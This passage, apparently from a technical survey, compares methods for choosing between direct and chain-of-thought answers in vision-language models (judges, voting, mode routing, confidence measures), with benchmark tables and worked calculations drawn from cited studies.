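In DAVR, Qwen2-VL-7B writes the answer, and two small networks estimate its accuracy from the model's hidden state and from numerical representations of the question and answer. Two fine-tuned copies of a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then judge whether the answer is correct, wrong or uncertain, and DAVR takes the probability that each copy gives to the word "correct". The final score is a weighted average, with three quarters of the weight on the two outside judges and one quarter on the two networks.

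The competition's main measure, Φ₁₀₀, gives up to one point for a right answer, gives nothing for abstaining, and subtracts 100 points for a wrong answer. The table shows the effect of adding each part of DAVR.

| Source of confidence | Φ₁₀₀ | Questions answered at an error rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 30.9 | 37.8% |
| Both networks | 31.5 | 37.9% |
| Both networks and one outside judge | 36.3 | 43.1% |
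| Both networks and both outside judges | 39.6 | 45.7% |

The runner-up in the competition scored 32.1, so the two networks alone would not have won. The outside judges added 8.1 points, although Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored lower than Qwen2-VL-7B on VQAv2, a general set of questions about images (76.2% against 83.0%). A judge can therefore help even if it is worse at answering questions itself. But Wu and colleagues trained the judges on graded answers, and the ablation did not include a Qwen2-VL judge trained the same way, so the benefit may come from the training rather than from using a different model.

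DAVR's accuracy, 84.1%, is almost the same as the runner-up's because the system only decides whether to give an answer and never chooses between two. Choosing between direct and chain-of-thought answers would be difficult here, because a chain-of-thought prompt lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 from 83.0% to 65.9%. If exactly one of the two answers were correct on a quarter of the questions, a selector would have to choose correctly on more than 84% of those questions to beat the direct answers.

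### Voting, verification and refinement compared

Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025), in *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, compared voting with two alternatives on open and closed models. Best-of-N scores several chain-of-thought answers, using either token-likelihood confidence or a verifier model, and returns the one with the highest score. In self-refinement, the model criticises its answer and rewrites it. These are the results on MathVista:

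| MathVista accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | Mulberry-8B (open) | InternVL2.5-8B (open) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (closed) | GPT-4o mini (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 68.2% | 59.7% | 63.0% | 80.1% | 64.5% |
| Chain-of-thought | 69.7% | 62.1% | 63.0% | 84.8% | 65.9% |
| Majority vote | 79.6% | 70.6% | 73.5% | 84.4% | 68.2% |
| Best-of-N | 75.4% | 64.5% | 66.4% | 85.8% | 72.5% |
| Self-refinement | 67.8% | 57.8% | 60.2% | 89.6% | 73.0% |

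Voting was the best method for all three open models, scoring 8.5 to 10.4 points higher than a single chain of thought. Self-refinement made the open models worse but was the best method for both closed models. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 211 questions, so a one-point difference would be only about two questions.

On MMMU, the open models gained less:

| MMMU accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mulberry-8B | InternVL2.5-8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
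|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 36.7% | 28.6% | 39.5% | 61.0% | 32.4% |
| Chain-of-thought | 38.1% | 39.0% | 45.2% | 61.4% | 36.7% |
| Majority vote | 45.2% | 40.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% | 38.6% |
| Best-of-N, scored by a verifier | 47.1% | 37.1% | 43.3% | 67.6% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N, scored by token-likelihood confidence | 42.4% | 35.7% | 41.9% | – | – |
| Self-refinement | 37.6% | 38.1% | 40.0% | 67.6% | 42.9% |

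Both the verifier and the vote beat token-likelihood confidence for all three open models. The paper's figures don't clearly support Ahmadpour and colleagues' conclusion that an external verifier gives open models the most reliable gains. On MMMU, the verifier improved on a single chain of thought for only one of the three open models, and on MathVista, voting beat best-of-N for all three.

The verifier on MMMU was also a Gemini 2 model. With its help, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 47.1%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 61.0% by answering directly. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to strong outside judges, arguing that it is often more efficient to let a better model answer the question if one is available. When Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the answers, the verifier was apparently the same model or a close relative, so the 6.2-point gain over a single chain of thought looks more like evidence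 for self-assessment than for outside judges.

On MMBench, which mostly tests perception, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 132 of 162 questions right when it answered directly, 128 with chain-of-thought and 140 with voting. Gemini got 128, 138 and 139 right, respectively. These totals are sums of the published category results. Ahmadpour and colleagues suggest that voting can't help much when the model misperceives the image at the start, because every chain then reasons from the same mistake.

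A judge that checks the written steps against the image could catch such a mistake. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a separate model to find visual errors in the reasoning, and the answering model then rewrites its response. With a 3B model, this method beat majority voting on two visual test sets, V* and BLINK, at different numbers of samples. But part of its advantage may come from producing new answers, since it revises responses.

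### Weighting votes by probability

*Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against plain counting. It tests TACO, a method for reducing hallucinations, with two ways of scoring answers. In TACO, a language model breaks a response into simple yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a truck?", and rewords each one several times. The vision-language model answers every version, and the language model then corrects the response.

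The first score is consistency, the share of versions that receive the majority answer. The second is a form of token-likelihood confidence, which adds up the probabilities the model gave to its answers and divides the total by the number of versions. Suppose the model answers yes to three versions, with probability 0.55 each, and no to the other two, with probability 0.95 each. Counting favours yes by three to two, but the summed probabilities favour no by 1.90 to 1.65.

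The table compares the two scores with direct answers on POPE, which asks whether objects are present in an image, and HallusionBench, a set of questions designed to provoke hallucinations. Claude 3 Sonnet was the helper that wrote and reworded the questions.

| Accuracy | Direct | Consistency | Token-likelihood confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (adversarial), LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.6% | 83.5% | 84.9% |
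| POPE (adversarial), CogVLM2 | 84.8% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| HallusionBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.6% | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| HallusionBench, CogVLM2 | 53.1% | 60.5% | 63.9% |

Token-likelihood confidence scores higher in all four comparisons, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the helper, its lead shrinks to between zero and 0.5 points. On AMBER, which tests image descriptions, using either score cut the share of LLaVA's responses with hallucinations from 49.5% to about 29%. For CogVLM2, consistency did slightly better (36.6% against 37.1%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from splitting and rewording the questions, and only a little from the probabilities. The probability score also still depends on the number of votes, so these results support weighting the votes rather than dropping the count.

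Larger tests on text found no benefit from weighting. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain majority vote, and the weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. Part of the difference may be that TACO's yes-or-no answers involve no written reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the final answer predicted a correct answer with reasoning turned off and a wrong one with it turned on.

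The evidence from TACO is also limited to two older models. In the version published in 2026, Liu and colleagues added the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B but tested it only with consistency, which lowered its hallucination rate on AMBER from 34.8% to 28.4%.

A selector could use the rewording step. If the direct answer is that a bird is below a giraffe and the chain-of-thought answer is that it is above, the model could answer several versions of both "Is the bird below the giraffe?" and "Is the bird above the giraffe?" Both questions are necessary because models tend to answer yes. On HallusionBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes about 12 percentage points too often, and TACO with consistency removed the excess. The extra questions take more compute, since checking four facts with five wordings each requires 20 calls to the vision-language model and six to the helper.

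### How shared errors defeat voting

Voting assumes that mistakes are at least partly independent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for what happens when they aren't. If each of N voters is right with probability p, and the average correlation between two voters being right is ρ, the share of right votes has variance

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

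If ρ = 0, the variance shrinks toward zero as the number of voters grows, but with any positive ρ it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. N correlated votes reduce the variance only as much as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes would. If ρ is 0.3, 15 votes are equivalent to about 2.9 independent ones, and adding more votes cannot raise that number above about 3.3.

Voting does harm when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote among many samples is almost always wrong. This happens often on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of 198 hard science problems for a small Qwen model and on 65.7% for a small Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for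 Llama, because accuracy rose a lot on a few problems.

Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match, but it also leaves fewer problems on which shared errors can mislead the vote. Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on and off, using the same weights. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, two wrong answers from the 8B model matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Matches were more common with reasoning in all ten comparisons. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Because wrong answers match more often with reasoning, a second chain of thought may be a poor tie-breaker for a selector when the first one is wrong.

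Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Weak models can also outvote better ones, as happened when Alazraki and colleagues combined nine systems on Encyclopedic-VQA.

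A better use of agreement may be to decide when to call another model. Saluru (2026), in *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro three times on questions about video clips. If all three answers matched, the system returned that answer. Otherwise, it returned the answer from Claude Opus 4.8, which was given 24 still frames from the clip.

On the 172 test questions, the three Gemini runs scored 76.1%, 78.5% and 80.2%. A majority vote scored 77.4%, slightly below their average, while the combined system scored 82.0%. On a larger set of 1,001 questions, Gemini's answers differed between runs on 207, and sending those to Claude raised accuracy from 67.0% for the best Gemini run to 68.4%, a gain of about 14 questions. Saluru also tried accepting Claude's answer only when it matched the Gemini majority. This lowered the test score to 79.8%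 because it discarded Claude's answer when Gemini's majority was wrong.

The same approach could work for a direct answer and a chain-of-thought answer, with the outside model called only when they differ. It would still miss errors that both answers share, and the outside model may share them too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that model judges' errors are about as correlated across providers as within a single provider, and that more accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. It proposes using a small set of trusted examples to choose between a majority vote and methods that discount agreement among judges with correlated errors.

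## The case for choosing the mode before answering

Scoring, judging and voting all start after the model has written at least two answers. If a direct answer of a few tokens was right, the 1,500 tokens of reasoning in the chain-of-thought answer were wasted. Mode routing avoids this by using the question to choose the mode, so the model answers only once.

### How much reasoning is unnecessary

Huang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, estimated how much reasoning is unnecessary by giving 1,000 random questions to Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. The model could answer 32.1% of them correctly when told to reply directly, and 36.7% without reasoning when it had only its own written description of the image. One question showed a cat and asked what kind of ball such animals traditionally play with. In its usual mode, the model wrote about cats,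 cartoons, knitting and sweaters before answering "yarn".

The 32.1% includes lucky guesses, but it probably understates how much reasoning a system could skip, because reasoning is also wasted on questions that the model gets wrong either way. In the counts by Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct needed its reasoning to get the right answer on only 96 of 436 MathVerse questions. A perfect router would therefore reason on only those 22% and lose no correct answers, but identifying them is hard.

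### What each approach costs

Huang and colleagues also report that the Instruct version of Qwen3-VL-4B averages 136 tokens per question on MMBench, while the Thinking version averages 1,467. On MathVista the averages are closer, at 878 and 1,724, presumably because the Instruct version also works through many maths problems in writing.

The table uses these figures as the token counts for answering directly and for reasoning. The two answers are assumed to differ on 30% of questions, and when they do, a judge gives two verdicts of 200 tokens each. The router uses 5 tokens to decide and chooses reasoning for 40% of questions.

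| Tokens written per question | MMBench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 136 | 878 |
| Always reasoning | 1,467 | 1,724 |
| Both, plus a judge | 136 + 1,467 + 0.3 × 400 = 1,723 | 878 + 1,724 + 0.3 × 400 = 2,722 |
| Routing | 5 + 0.6 × 136 + 0.4 × 1,467 = 673 | 5 + 0.6 × 878 + 0.4 × 1,724 = 1,221 |

Routing uses 54% fewer tokens than always reasoning on MMBench and 29% fewer on MathVista. Producing both answers uses 17% more tokens than always reasoning on MMBench and 58% more on MathVista. A selector that uses token probabilities needs no judge, but it still can't use fewer tokens than always reasoning, because it always generates the chain of thought.

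These counts exclude input tokens. A judge has to process the image again along with both answers, though processing input is much faster per token than generating output. The model can also generate both answers in parallel, so the added delay can be small.

### Routing without training

Tu, Ye and colleagues, in *Mitigating Low-Quality Reasoning in MLLMs*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, argue that vision-language models can already tell simple questions from difficult ones. Their method asks for an answer in a single word or phrase and measures the entropy of the first token,

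H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible token. If the model gives one option 97% and another 3%, H is about 0.13. If it spreads its probability evenly over four options, H is 1.39. When H is below a threshold, the model answers directly, and otherwise it reasons step by step. The threshold is the average entropy on a small sample of questions.

On M3CoT, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, Qwen2-VL-7B's direct answers were 97% accurate in the tenth with the lowest entropy and 24% accurate in the tenth with the highest. Entropy therefore indicates when direct answers are unreliable, but a router must also predict whether reasoning would do better, because some questions are hard in both modes.

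The full method also strengthens the model's attention to relevant parts of the image while it reasons. An ablation tests the routing alone:

| Accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B | CoMT | MMStar | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to reason | 28.1% | 51.2% | 65.3% |
| Always step by step | 28.4% | 53.6% | 63.8% |
| Step by step only when entropy is high | 29.3% | 54.5% | 67.4% |

Routing beat both fixed modes on all three sets and cut the average output from 213 tokens to 74. It gained only 0.9 to 2.1 points over the better fixed mode, and the prompt may explain part of that gain. Without an instruction to reason, the model wrote about 36 tokens on average across the paper's eight benchmarks, so the first row doesn't show how accurate the router's one-word answers would have been on every question.

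This method has to begin a direct answer before it can decide. Loem and Hashimoto (2026), in *いつ考え，いつ即答するか* ("When to think, when to answer at once"), tested a router in which the model gets the question and the task name, but not the image, and writes either "direct" or "cot". They used MMDocBench, a set of questions about document images. On the tasks that mainly need reasoning, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct scored 51.9% with direct answers, 65.0% with chain-of-thought and 70.4% with the router. Gemma-3-4B gained much less, scoring 31.0% with chain-of-thought and 31.6% with the router.

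When the models instead chose a mode and answered within a single response, Qwen scored 61.8% and Gemma 29.0%, both worse than when they always used chain-of-thought. The separate router may have had an advantage because its prompt named the task, such as counting or arithmetic, which suggests whether to reason. An ordinary user wouldn't supply that label.

In a broader test on text, asking the model which mode to use worked poorly. Tan, He and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of choosing a mode on three sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model in *The Zero-Step Thinking*. To make the model skip its reasoning, they supplied its thinking section in advance, either empty or with a statement that it had finished thinking.

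The table gives results for the 7B model on MATH-500 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The "random" columns, calculated from the published figures, show what a router would score if it skipped reasoning equally often but chose the questions at random.

| Method | MATH-500 | Random | Tokens | GPQA | Random | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reasoning | 93.0% | – | 4,100 | 47.5% | – | 8,447 |
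| Never reasoning | 78.0% | – | 781 | 19.2% | – | 688 |
| Model states its confidence | 82.6% | 81.5% | 1,776 | 29.3% | 32.1% | 4,093 |
| Model says whether to reason | 90.0% | 89.0% | 3,381 | 38.9% | 41.6% | 6,925 |
| Token probabilities of a trial answer | 93.2% | 91.7% | 3,912 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 8,269 |
| Entropy of a trial answer | 92.6% | 91.7% | 3,871 | 48.0% | 39.9% | 6,693 |

The two methods that ask the model in words barely beat random choice on MATH-500 and did worse than random on GPQA. Methods based on internal signals kept nearly all the accuracy, but on MATH-500 they saved only about 5% of the tokens. Tan, He and colleagues picked the thresholds for these methods by hand to show their best results, so a user who had to set one in advance would probably get worse results.

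Skipping the reasoning doesn't always save tokens either. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the 32B model wrote 13,933 tokens when told that it had finished thinking and 11,155 when it reasoned normally. Tan, He and colleagues suggest that the model starts reasoning again in its answer.

### Training on paired runs

If a model can't tell from the question which mode to use, training may teach it to. *Switch-Reasoner* (Fang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains the Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B to do this. The prompt tells the model to answer directly if it can do so reliably, and otherwise to call a tool named require_think. The tool only returns an instruction to reason before answering, but calling it makes the choice of mode explicit, so training can reward that choice.

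The training uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model responds several times, choosing its own mode each time. Each response earns a base reward for a correct answer and the right format.
2. The model also answers four times in forced direct mode and four times in forced thinking mode.
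3. If thinking succeeds at least 50 percentage points more often, the question counts as "must-think". If direct answers succeed at least 75% of the time and beat thinking by at least 25 points, it counts as "safe-direct". All other questions count as "uncertain".
4. A response gains 0.03 if its mode matches the label and loses 0.03 if it doesn't. Uncertain questions bring neither.

A controller also watches the balance between modes, because training can otherwise collapse into using only one. If direct answers are more accurate in a batch but make up less than 20% of responses, the controller multiplies the base reward of thinking responses in the next batch by a factor below 1. It penalises direct responses in the opposite case. The total reward is

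base reward × controller's factor + route reward.

If direct answers are right once in four tries and thinking is right every time, the difference is 75 points and the question is labeled must-think. If both modes are right every time, the difference is zero and the question is labeled uncertain. The labels therefore give the model no reason to skip reasoning on questions that both modes always get right, even though reasoning is wasted there. With only four runs per mode, the labels are also noisy. If each mode has a 50% chance of being right, the question will be labeled must-think about 14% of the time and safe-direct about 23% of the time.

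Fang and colleagues tested the models on 11 tasks and compared them with versions trained to use one mode throughout:

| | Mathematics | Charts and documents | Locating objects | General | Overall | Questions reasoned on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, always thinking | 71.9 | 91.5 | 61.4 | 64.8 | 70.7 | 100% |
| 4B, always direct | 43.4 | 91.5 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 65.0 | 0% |
| 4B, Switch-Reasoner | 67.2 | 91.7 | 60.3 | 68.3 | 71.6 | 51.5% |
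| 8B, always thinking | 73.6 | 93.0 | 60.1 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 100% |
| 8B, always direct | 48.2 | 92.3 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 65.8 | 0% |
| 8B, Switch-Reasoner | 68.8 | 92.6 | 58.9 | 68.8 | 72.2 | 37.7% |

The models skipped reasoning on about half to three fifths of questions without lowering the overall score. The share of tokens saved is probably smaller, since the questions they still reason about tend to need longer chains. In mathematics, routing lowered the score by nearly five points for both model sizes, so someone who mainly asks maths questions is better off letting the model reason every time.

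The overall gains over always thinking, 0.9 and 0.4 points, are too small to show that routing improves accuracy. When Fang and colleagues used eight forced runs per mode instead of four, the 4B model's score fell from 71.6 to 70.4. More runs should make the labels more accurate, so this drop suggests that scores vary by about a point for other reasons. The paired runs themselves added 0.8 points for the 4B model and 0.2 for the 8B model. With them, the 4B model reasoned on 52% of questions instead of 86%, but the 8B model reasoned on 38% instead of 30%.

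Huang and colleagues trained a similar router, AVR, and counted the tokens it used. AVR can also describe the image and then answer without further reasoning. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, AVR-4B scored 85.6% with 59 tokens per question, while the Thinking version scored 81.3% with 477. On MathVista, AVR-4B used fewer tokens than the Thinking version (489 vs. 1,724) but scored lower (43.1% vs. 45.8%).

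AVR's reward is designed to give up some accuracy to save tokens, which helps to explain the loss on MathVista. A fully reasoned answer earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong, while a direct answer earns 1.5 if right and −0.5 if wrong. If reasoning is right with probability r and a direct answer with probability d, the direct answer has the higher expected reward when 2d − 0.5 > r. For example, if reasoning would be right 90% of the time, a direct answer only has to be right more than 70% of the time. This calculation leaves out a bonus for variety, which fades to zero during training, and a factor that shrinks the reward for responses longer than 300 tokens.

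### Training on answers written in advance

Lin, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, avoid generating new responses throughout training. Their method, DR-BOLT, collects answers from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking beforehand, then trains a single model to imitate the better ones. Each answer gets a reward

R = accuracy + format bonus − length penalty,

and the higher the reward, the more weight the answer has in training. For each question, the share of direct answers that the model should learn to give is

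αZ_d / (αZ_d + (1 − α)Z_c),

where Z_d is the average of exp(R/β) over the direct answers and Z_c is the same average over the reasoned ones. α is the starting share of direct answers, set at 0.5, and β controls how strongly rewards matter.

For example, suppose β is 0.1, a right answer earns 1, and reasoning has a length penalty of 0.05. If both modes are always right, the target is to answer directly 62% of the time. If direct answers are right 25% of the time and reasoned answers 75%, the target falls to 35%. Unlike Switch-Reasoner's labels, this reward favours a direct answer when both modes succeed.

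The collected answers were 70% direct and 30% reasoned, so DR-BOLT multiplies the weights of direct answers by 0.5/0.7 and those of reasoned answers by 0.5/0.3 to balance the two modes. Without this correction, the trained model reasoned on 0.13% of questions, and its MathVision accuracy fell from 60.6% to 26.0%.

The next table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the average number of words per response. The GRPO column shows a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU.

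| | Instruct | Thinking | GRPO | DR-BOLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 94.3% (7) | 95.4% (288) | 96.2% (201) | 96.7% (20) |
| MathVision | 24.4% (396) | 36.8% (5,775) | 46.3% (2,498) | 60.6% (1,058) |
| DynaMath | 61.3% (206) | 65.4% (2,697) | 76.9% (1,402) | 79.9% (371) |
| MMMU-Pro | 27.8% (265) | 37.7% (3,082) | 49.8% (2,006) | 58.1% (386) |

DR-BOLT produced 82% to 93% fewer words than the Thinking model. Across the last three sets, it reasoned on 24.1% of questions. Training it took 69.7 hours, compared with 202.4 for GRPO.

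However, routing can't explain all of the improvement in accuracy. If the Instruct and Thinking models made independent errors on MathVision, always picking the better of their two answers would score about 52%. That would account for about 15 of the 24 points by which DR-BOLT beat the Thinking model, so at least the other 9 probably came from better answers. The starting scores may also be too low, since Huang and colleagues measured 48.2% for the same Thinking model on MathVision.

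Comparisons that use the same collected answers are more informative about the method. Training that weighted answers by reward alone reached 42.1% on MathVision with 3,803 words, and the model still reasoned on 60.4% of questions across the last three sets. A version of preference training, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reached 56.8% with 1,398 words. DR-BOLT was more accurate than either and used fewer words.

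### Stopping early or voting

A system can also save computation through early exit, which means starting to reason and stopping when more reasoning seems unnecessary. Tan and colleagues, who developed YOTO, compared early exit with voting and with DART, a router that generates two direct answers and reasons only if they differ. The table shows average accuracy over six visual reasoning benchmarks and, in brackets, tokens per question in thousands. The early-exit row uses a probe that estimates from the hidden state whether the current answer is right.

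| | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always thinking | 37.3% (17.3) | 60.0% (13.6) | 75.2% (9.1) |
| Early exit | 43.2% (17.3) | 63.6% (13.6) | 76.1% (9.1) |
| Vote of three direct answers | 45.1% (19.9) | 63.3% (9.7) | 71.5% (6.0) |
| Vote of eight direct answers | 49.3% (51.4) | 66.1% (25.8) | 73.6% (16.0) |
| DART | 44.3% (26.6) | 65.2% (13.6) | 75.1% (7.7) |
| YOTO | 50.3% (21.0) | 66.7% (22.1) | 77.0% (14.4) |

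This kind of early exit saved almost no tokens, and it improved accuracy mainly by forcing an answer from chains of thought that would otherwise have ended without one. On MathVision, the 0.8B model finished fewer than half of its chains and the 2B model finished 64.5%. When the 2B model finished, it was right 62.2% of the time, compared with 40.1% overall.

Whether voting is better depends on how often the model finishes its chain of thought. For the 2B model, a vote of three direct answers nearly matched early exit with 29% fewer tokens. For the 4B model, which usually finishes, early exit beat even the vote of eight and used just over half as many tokens. DART did well for the two larger models but trailed the vote of eight by five points for the smallest, because it relies on a chain of thought, which that model often doesn't finish.

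The direct answers in this test are short written solutions, averaging 2,000 to 7,000 tokens, so the measurements of token use don't apply to one-word answers. The vote would use far fewer tokens with one-word answers, though it would probably be less accurate on mathematics.

### What a router cannot see

The main counterargument, in favour of self-selection, is that a router decides without seeing either answer. Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, direct answers are right 50% of the time and reasoned ones 60%, independently of each other. The best a router can do is always choose reasoning, which scores 60%. At least one of the two answers is right 80% of the time, so a selector that sees both and can recognise the right one could score up to 20 points higher.

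The evidence on untrained routers supports this reply. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, the methods that held up best had the model produce a trial answer first and measured its confidence in that answer. Tu, Ye and colleagues also rely on the first token of an answer. These methods work partly because they generate at least part of an answer before choosing a mode, which a pure router does not do.

A router also has no direct answer to fall back on if it chooses reasoning and the chain never reaches an answer, whereas a selector does. YOTO addresses this by monitoring the chain. With the 0.8B model on MathVision, it abandoned 89% of the chains it started, and 91% of those would have failed.

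When the direct answer is short, a system can get some of both advantages by always writing it first, reasoning only if confidence in it is low, and then choosing between the two answers. On the MMBench figures, reasoning on 40% of questions would take 136 + 0.4 × 1,467 = 723 tokens per question, not counting any tokens used to choose between the answers, compared with 673 for routing. The system would still accept wrong direct answers when its confidence in them is high.

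None of these studies compares routing with self-selection with equal token budgets. Tan and colleagues do match budgets, and YOTO beat the best early-exit method by up to 5.9 points at 20,000 tokens per question, but they don't test a model that judges its own two answers. A fair comparison would also let the router use the tokens it saves. In the MMBench example, it would have about 1,050 tokens per question left over, enough for seven more direct answers and a vote.

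## Can confidence in the two answers be compared?

A selector has to compare the model's two answers, unlike a router, which chooses a mode before the model has answered. Suppose the model gives its direct answer a probability of 0.80 and its chain-of-thought answer a probability of 0.95. Returning the chain-of-thought answer makes sense only if its higher probability means it is more likely to be right. If writing out reasoning raises the probability of whatever answer follows, the comparison will favour chain-of-thought even when its answer is wrong.

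Welch and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that this happens in vision-language models.

### How to measure confidence with and without reasoning

They gave four instruction-tuned models (Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B) the same questions with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. They also tested the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

The questions came from OK-VQA, MathVista, a version of MMMU-Pro with the question printed inside the image, and Oxford-IIIT Pet, where the task is to name the breed of a cat or dog. The pet photographs served as a control, because reasoning should barely help a model recognise a breed.

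In the main confidence measures below, y₁ to y_L are the tokens of the final answer, and each probability depends on the image, the question, any reasoning and the earlier answer tokens.

- **Sequence probability** is the product P(y₁) × P(y₂) × … × P(y_L).
- **Perplexity** is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the same probabilities, so lower values mean more confidence.
- **Mean token entropy** is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over the positions in the answer.
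- **Monte Carlo sequence entropy** is the average of −log P(answer) over ten sampled answers.
- **Self-reported confidence** is P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) when the model has to say whether it is confident in its answer.
- **Consistency** is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one.

The first four use the probabilities of the answer tokens. Monte Carlo entropy and consistency both need ten samples, but they can give opposite results. If five samples end in 12 and five in 15, each with a probability of 0.99, the entropy is about 0.01, which suggests near certainty, but the consistency is only 0.5.

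Welch and colleagues compare the measures by their prediction rejection ratio. Suppose two of four answers are wrong. Discarding answers at random leaves an expected error rate of 50%. With a perfect measure, the two wrong answers are discarded first, so the error rate falls from 50% to 33%, then 0% and 0%, and the gaps below 50% add up to about 117 points. With another measure, a wrong answer is discarded first, then a right one, then the other wrong one. The error rate goes from 50% to 33%, 50% and 0%, and the gaps add up to about 67 points, so this measure's ratio is 67/117, or 0.57. A negative ratio means the measure is worse than discarding at random.

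### Ranking quality before and after reasoning

The table shows the ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B. "Direct" is the instruction-tuned model without a chain-of-thought prompt, "Prompted" is the same model with one, and "Thinking" is the reasoning-trained variant.

| | MathVista, direct | MathVista, prompted | MathVista, Thinking | OK-VQA, direct | OK-VQA, prompted | OK-VQA, Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
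| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% | 55.9% | 52.1% | 56.0% |
| Sequence probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| Perplexity | 0.406 | 0.178 | −0.050 | 0.498 | 0.176 | 0.071 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.413 | 0.171 | −0.056 | 0.510 | 0.174 | 0.065 |
| Monte Carlo sequence entropy | 0.440 | 0.279 | 0.036 | 0.515 | 0.322 | 0.278 |
| Self-reported confidence | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 | 0.465 | 0.441 | 0.190 |
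| Consistency | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |

On MathVista, reasoning made the model more accurate, but its token probabilities became a much poorer guide to which answers were right. For the Thinking variant, perplexity was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Consistency improved a lot.

Both token-based measures, sequence probability and perplexity, ranked answers worse with reasoning in all 16 pairings of the four instruction-tuned models and four datasets. InternVL3-9B had one of the largest drops. On MathVista, its perplexity ratio fell from 0.689 to 0.108, although its accuracy barely changed (63.7% against 62.6%).

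Consistency improved in all 12 comparisons on the three question-answering sets, but it got worse for all four models on the pet photographs, falling from 0.525 to 0.264 for Qwen3-VL-8B. This may be because a model that confuses two breeds makes the same mistake in most of its samples. Welch and colleagues describe consistency as robust under reasoning, which fits the question-answering results but not the pet results.

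Self-reported confidence is harder to interpret. It improved in only 6 of the 16 comparisons, and the Thinking variant's 0.291 on MathVista is well below the 0.473 for direct answers. The procedure also differs between modes. In both, the prompt includes the model's earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it, but with chain-of-thought the model reasons again before answering yes or no. The rise from 0.473 to 0.557 may therefore come from this second round of reasoning. If so, a selector might get a better score for direct answers by having the model reason about them before rating them.

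Part of the drop on MathVista may occur because reasoning corrects the easy mistakes and leaves errors that are hard to detect with any score. But on OK-VQA and the pet photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B became less accurate with reasoning, and its token-based ranking also got worse.

Calibration changed in a similar way. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. Without reasoning, sequence probability had a lower error than consistency or self-reported confidence in 13 of 16 comparisons. With reasoning, consistency had the lowest error in 13 of 16. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, the error of sequence probability rose from 0.047 without reasoning to 0.200 with it.

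### Implicit answer conditioning

Welch and colleagues attribute the drop to what they call implicit answer conditioning. A model generates each token from everything before it, including its own reasoning. Once the reasoning has reached an answer, the tokens of that answer become very probable, whether it is right or wrong. In one example, the model answers "3 inches" both with and without reasoning, when the right answer is 2. Its confidence is higher with reasoning and rises sharply as the text converges on 3.

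In symbols, let s(y | x) be the confidence in an answer y given only the input x, and s(y | x, r) the confidence after reasoning r. The shift is

Δs = s(y | x, r) − s(y | x).

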